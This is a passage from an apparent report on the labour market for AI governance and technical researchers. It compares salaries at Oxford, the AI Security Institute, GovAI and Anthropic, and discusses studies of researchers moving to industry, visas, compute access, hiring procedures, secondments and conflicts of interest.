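| GovAI | London | £84,000–£103,500 | 2 years, renewable |
| Anthropic | London | £260,000–£370,000, plus equity | No end date stated |

The minimum salaries at the AI Security Institute and GovAI are about 70% higher than Oxford's, and Anthropic's is more than five times Oxford's. Anthropic's pay has also risen quickly. An earlier version of its advert listed a maximum of £270,000.

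Pensions change the comparison less than the advertised rates might suggest. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, which is only £44,195 because the rest of the pay is a technical allowance. That is about £12,800, or 15% of total pay at the bottom of the range. Oxford contributes 14.5% and GovAI 10%.

London's high living costs don't explain most of the gap. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was offering £45,000 to £50,000 for a fixed-term London post in its center for technology and security, slightly less than the senior Oxford researcher would earn.

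Junior researchers face a similar pay gap. Oxford's junior verification post starts at £40,178, while the AI Security Institute's lowest technical grade starts at £65,000. GovAI pays its *Research Scholars*, who hold one-year visiting posts, £75,000 to £95,000 in London.

In the United States, the pay gap depends more on rank. GovAI's research fellows in Washington typically earn $134,500 to $170,000, roughly twice what MIT FutureTech advertised for a postdoc. But Harvard Kennedy School's range for its new technology professors started at $165,000, so a hybrid researcher who gets a faculty post there can stay in a university without taking a pay cut.

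People who move to a nonprofit or a government institute don't necessarily get more job security. GovAI's contracts are the same length as Oxford's, although GovAI may renew them. In one 2024 advert, the government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, offered 12 to 24 months.

### Who leaves academic AI research, and when

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers by linking their publications to US Census employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves from universities to industry became more common after 2017, mainly because more young researchers left for large, established companies.

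People who moved permanently to industry saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar academics who changed jobs within academia. That is a large increase, but far smaller than news reports about AI pay would suggest. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. The data end before ChatGPT was released, so the gap may well be wider now.

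Companies also seem to recruit people as soon as they show promise. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied people submitting for the first time to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for accepted and rejected papers. Luck partly decides which borderline papers get in, so the researchers could compare accepted authors with similar authors whose papers of similar quality were rejected.

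An accepted paper raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. These figures may understate the pull of AI companies because they exclude moves to OpenAI and Anthropic.

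This is a problem for centers that want technically strong hybrids. Oxford's interpretability post paid about £50,000 and required publications at conferences like ICLR, so anyone who qualified was also likely to interest companies that pay several times more.

The result also differed by sex. An accepted paper raised the chance of a tenure-track job only for female students, and the chance of a job at a top company only for male students. Miserocchi and colleagues don't establish why.

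### Are more new doctorates staying?

Recent figures are more encouraging for universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada taking academic jobs rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

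The change may have since reversed. The AI Index relies on the Computing Research Association's annual survey. In the latest results, reported in CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, academia's share of new US computing doctorates with known jobs fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, while industry's rose from 54.8% to 61.4%. The trend may have been different for AI doctorates, but AI and machine learning are the most common specialties.

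Academic jobs are also often temporary. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that computing departments hired 113 people straight from a doctorate in 2025, 57 of them as postdocs. Many of those postdocs will have to choose between a university and a company again within a year or two.

Professors seem much less likely to leave for industry. Departments reported that only 7.5% of faculty departures in 2025 were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic jobs. These figures may miss professors who go to a company on leave or work for one part-time. They also cover all of computing, so moves to industry could be more common in AI.

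Universities lose some people before hiring them. In CRA's figures, the most common reason departments gave for an unfilled post was that candidates had turned down their offers. Some of those candidates probably chose another university, so the figures don't show how often a company outbid a university.

Returning can be difficult too. Computing departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, and most of them went into teaching or other jobs off the tenure track. A researcher who leaves to pay off debts, planning to become a professor later, risks not getting a tenure-track job.

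### What is known about governance researchers

The evidence on people in AI governance is anecdotal. GovAI's former staff have gone to governments, think tanks, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but GovAI doesn't report how many went to each or how many returned to universities. Stephen Casper, by contrast, moved from a residency at the AI Security Institute to a faculty post at Harvard.

The largest pay offers don't reflect the choices most hybrid researchers face. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, but it went to someone who had co-founded a company that trained AI agents. A researcher who designs rules for data centres is unlikely to get a similar offer.

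Stated plans are also weaker evidence than job changes. For *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in US biomedical labs in March 2025, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months before, though the earlier figure came from respondents' memories. At the time of the survey, the government was disrupting the federal funding that those labs rely on.

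### Computing power and unreleased models

Some technical governance work is very hard to do in a university. The AI Security Institute offers its researchers plenty of computing power and access to several companies' models before release. One possible project there would compare how easily people can monitor different AI systems' written reasoning, using records that the companies don't publish. A university researcher could try the same methods on models with public weights, but wouldn't learn whether the methods work on the most capable systems.

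Universities are also short of computing power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this shortage as one reason AI researchers move to industry, and notes that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

Whether researchers need a large cluster or an unreleased model depends on the research. Treaty design needs neither, and Oxford's engineering laboratories already have the equipment for studying chips' power use. Centers that can't afford much computing could therefore concentrate on verification, hardware and law, and leave most testing of the newest models to institutes with access to them.

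### Slow hiring

Universities hire more slowly than AI companies. The AI Security Institute had the same problem, because the civil service normally requires an open competition for each job. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), leading AI specialists normally expect about a week between applying and starting work.

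The commission, which regulates government hiring, let the institute fill some specialist jobs without a full competition. The institute had to hold technical and behavioral interviews and report on how it used these exceptions. Hiring there probably still takes longer than a week, since the institute's June advert lists up to six stages. But a university can probably change its procedures if a government department can.

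Faster hiring tends to favor people the employer already knows, while an open competition gives outsiders a chance. The commission also describes exceptions as a way to get skills for a fixed period, so they are a poor model for permanent posts. A quick appointment doesn't help much if the researcher's contract ends several months before the next grant begins.

### Visas

Immigration rules affect a large share of possible recruits. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of people who earned US doctorates in AI-related software fields in 2024 were not US residents. It expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling.

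The main US work visa for skilled staff is the H-1B. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, more than most postdocs earn in a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The order was to last 12 months unless Trump extended it, so the fee may no longer apply. Universities can often bring in postdocs on exchange visas instead, but these are temporary. The fee therefore gives universities another reason to offer foreign researchers short posts.

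US visa rules can also keep people in universities, which are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas. Companies usually have to enter a lottery for them, and GovAI can support US visas only in exceptional cases. A foreign researcher in Boston may therefore find it easier to take another postdoc than to move to a nonprofit in Washington.

In Britain, visas give universities less of an advantage. GovAI and Anthropic both sponsor them, and the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But some of its jobs need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

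### New demand from companies

Demand for hybrid researchers may soon increase. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

An auditor has to understand how a system works and what the rules require, so hybrids are obvious candidates. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company could meet the first one by moving existing staff into a new team. The auditing firms seem more likely to recruit from universities, because they need people who don't work for the companies they will audit.

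### Freedom to choose questions and publish

Professors can usually choose their own research questions, but researchers hired on grants have less choice. For example, Oxford's verification researchers will join a grant-funded project whose subject is already set.

Some employers outside universities offer as much freedom as universities do. GovAI gives fellows substantial autonomy over their projects and lets them choose how to publish. The AI Security Institute promises opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". By contrast, Anthropic says it works as one team on a few large research efforts, so a researcher there is less likely to pursue an idea that nobody else considers a priority.

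Universities have a clearer advantage over companies in publishing. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry produced 65% fewer papers a year and many more patents. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that the work of people who move also tends to become less novel and less influential. The drop in publishing matters for governance because a regulator can't use a test that a company keeps secret. But some of those researchers may have wanted to build products and would have published less even if they had stayed.

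### Independence, students and job security

Universities should, in principle, take on questions too speculative or long-term to interest shareholders, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A tenured professor is well placed to do this and can criticize an AI company without risking their salary.

A postdoc with 18 months left is much less secure. They may be reluctant to publish a paper that embarrasses a company they are likely to apply to next, even though it has never paid them. They also have little time for long-term questions. GovAI and the AI Security Institute are separate from the AI companies too, so leaving a university doesn't have to mean working for an AI company.

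Some academics stay in universities because they can teach and supervise students. This also benefits professors most, since they supervise most doctoral students. Postdocs may supervise research assistants, but GovAI's fellows also mentor junior researchers and earn considerably more than postdocs.

Job security is a strong reason for professors to stay and may partly explain why so few of them leave for industry. It is also becoming more valuable. US colleges employed 6.6% fewer full-time staff in 2025 than the year before, while the number of tenure-track faculty rose 7%, according to Higher Ed Dive. Researchers on two-year contracts can only hope for that security. Staying makes financial sense for them if they have a good chance of a faculty job or value academic work enough to accept lower pay. A center that offers neither a permanent post nor a realistic route to one should expect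 people to leave.

### Leave, secondments and part-time work

Some researchers keep a university post while working elsewhere. For a professor, the simplest way to do this is to take leave. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud and later returned to co-found HAI. Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, has been research director of the AI Security Institute. Both had permanent academic jobs to go back to.

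A secondment, in which one employer lends a researcher to another, could be especially useful to a hybrid researcher, because someone who has worked in a government institute will know which technical proposals officials can use. Past holders of GovAI's one-year visiting post have used it for government secondments. But a postdoc who spends a year in government gives up half of a two-year contract unless the university and the funder agree to extend it.

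Part-time work is harder to arrange with some employers. An AI Security Institute advert, reposted in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, requires at least four days a week for at least 24 months. That leaves at most one day a week for the university, which is enough to co-supervise a student but probably not to run a project.

Companies can be more flexible with well-known people. Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to run Meta's AI research lab. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have become a larger source of income for AI academics since about 2017. Their data exclude most consulting, so the true share is probably higher.

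Visiting fellowships involve the weakest ties to a university. Oxford would not let Allan Dafoe combine a university post with his job at DeepMind, but he is now a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

### Conflicts of interest

Critics object that researchers who take a company's money can't be trusted to study the rules it should follow. These researchers may soften a conclusion or avoid a subject that would annoy their employer. Avoidance is harder to detect because it leaves no paper to examine.

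Some indirect evidence supports this concern. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes earlier research finding that AI work by companies, alone or with universities, increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods. But researchers who already have similar interests may choose to work with companies. Those studies also cover AI research in general, so they don't show that company money changes conclusions about regulation.

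Defenders of dual posts reply that without them, universities would often lose the researcher altogether. A professor who spends a day a week at a company can still teach, and can learn things about AI systems that no outsider could. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that professors who collaborate with industry can continue to do high-quality work. This is a good argument for letting a professor develop new chips or algorithms with a company, but it is much weaker when the professor audits that company or advises a government on how to regulate it.

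The usual safeguards are to disclose the connection and stay out of decisions that affect the company. Disclosure is worthwhile but leaves readers to guess how much the money mattered. Staying out of decisions works well for a researcher with a narrow conflict, such as a contract to test one product, but badly for someone who advises on general AI rules, since almost every rule would affect a leading AI company.

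Government secondments avoid most of these financial conflicts, though a researcher may later have to evaluate a policy they helped to write. Secondments seem better than company work for hybrids who want experience outside a university and hope to return. A conflict from company work can continue after the job ends, particularly if the researcher keeps shares, so a university should ask returning staff about their current employers, any shares they hold and any confidentiality agreements.
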